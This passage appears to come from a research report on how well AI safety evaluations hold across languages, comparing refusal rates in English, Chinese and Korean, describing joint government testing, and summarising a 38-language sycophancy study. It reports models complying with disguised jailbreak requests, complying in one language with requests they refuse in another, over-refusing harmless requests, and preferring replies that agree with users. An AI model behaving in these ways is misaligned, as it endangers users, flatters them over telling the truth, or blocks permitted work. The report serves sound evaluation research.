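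The lower risk scores in Korean probably did not result from weaker grading. When people graded a sample of 97 tasks, all five models in the sample scored lower in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is less certain.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's agreement with human graders was high in English (κ = 0.96) but lower across all ten languages (κ = 0.80 to 0.83). This may be partly because the graders relied on Google Translate for most of the languages.

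### Evidence for Chinese

For Chinese, the most direct recent evidence is about two small open models. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated several English safety tests into 11 languages and ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same items in each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

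| Requests | Llama, English | Llama, Chinese | Qwen, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from JBB-Behaviors | 94.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| 200 from XSTest | 97.5 | 91.2 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| 90 disguised ones from WildJailbreak | 28.9 | 42.2 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Llama was less safe in Chinese than in English on plain requests but safer on disguised ones. The open models in ROK-FORTRESS showed the same pattern in Korean, so it is less likely to be an accident of one test or language.

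Qwen was about equally safe in Chinese and English, but it refused 13.0% of harmless XSTest requests in Chinese and 6.4% in English. It does not seem to recognise harmless requests better in Chinese, even though Alibaba probably gave it more Chinese training than Meta gave Llama.

Translation may account for part of Llama's decline. A judge model labelled 5.4% of the harmful English requests as harmless after they were translated into Chinese, though it also made many mistakes in English. Qwen's refusals barely changed on the same translations, so translation cannot be the whole explanation. A similar comparison of current frontier models would be more useful, since both of these models date from 2024 and are far smaller.

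### Joint tests by governments

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested models in ten languages, including Korean, Mandarin and Cantonese. China did not take part. The participants aimed to develop a common method for multilingual safety tests and to see how well LLM judges match human graders.

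Singapore ran the tests on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and the UK as joint leaders with Singapore.

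Some countries took part in the exercise without gaining the means to test models themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. South Korea had more independence in a later exercise on AI agents, where it ran its own variation of the test.

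That exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants translated English tasks into eight languages, had native speakers check the translations, and used two LLM judges instead of one. They also translated the agents' and judges' instructions to see whether the language of the instructions affects the results, which is a sensible precaution given Llama 4 Scout's results on KMMLU-Pro.

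### Agreeing with the user

Besides complying with dangerous requests, a model can do harm through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters each, in 38 languages.

For each opinion, the researchers prepared one reply that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines, then calculated the model's loss per token on each instead of having it write a reply. If the agreeing reply has the lower loss, the model assigns it a higher probability per token, and the result counts as sycophantic. This method works even in languages that a model writes badly, but it only shows which of the two prepared replies is more probable, and the model might write something different itself.

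Shah and colleagues sorted the languages by the amount of training data available. In the 19 languages with the most data, including English, Chinese and Korean, the models preferred the agreeing reply between 20.5% and 37.3% of the time. In five languages with very little data, such as Khmer and Lao, the range was 35.2% to 57.2%. The gap between the two groups was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, for example, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral ones such as entertainment.

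Chinese and Korean are therefore in the group with better results, but an average over 19 languages could hide a substantial gap between Korean and English.

Shah and colleagues blame tokenizers that split a language's words into many pieces, because agreement rose with the number of tokens per word in the general-purpose models. They cannot establish the cause from this correlation, because languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have little training data. They also count any text between two spaces as a word, which makes unspaced Chinese text look far more fragmented than it is.

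### What an English-only evaluation supports

If GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 does well on a safety test in English, that is fair evidence that translating the same requests into Korean will not make the model much more dangerous. A good English result is weak evidence for an open model, given how the open models handled plain requests. Anyone planning to release an open model in South Korea should test it in Korean with both plain and disguised requests.

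A model that is safer in Korean on average may still comply in Korean with a request it refuses in English. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model refused a request in one language and complied in the other. In about two thirds, the model complied in English and refused in Korean, but in the other 336 it refused in English and complied in Korean. A developer who fixes a dangerous failure in English therefore needs to check that the fix also works in Korean.

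An English evaluation also cannot reveal harms that its authors did not think of. Gaikwad argues that every benchmark fixes a list of harms in advance, and that automated attackers search this list more thoroughly but do not add to it. He compares this to drug trials that left out women. The results could be sound for the men tested but did not show how the drugs affected women.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers learn of missing harms from real incidents and then fix them, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A Korean housing fraud that involves a chatbot may be well known in Seoul without the American team that decides what to test ever hearing of it.

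His small experiment is less convincing than his argument. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 to 375 prompts in five other languages, none of them Chinese or Korean. A program translated the prompts, and a small model graded the answers.

The experiment was a rough check that took about two hours on a laptop. A careful test takes much longer. The translators of ROK-FORTRESS needed 10 to 25 minutes for a task without a country and 30 to 60 minutes for one with a country, or roughly 430 to 900 hours for the whole suite. A frontier developer can easily spare that much time for a language with tens of millions of speakers.
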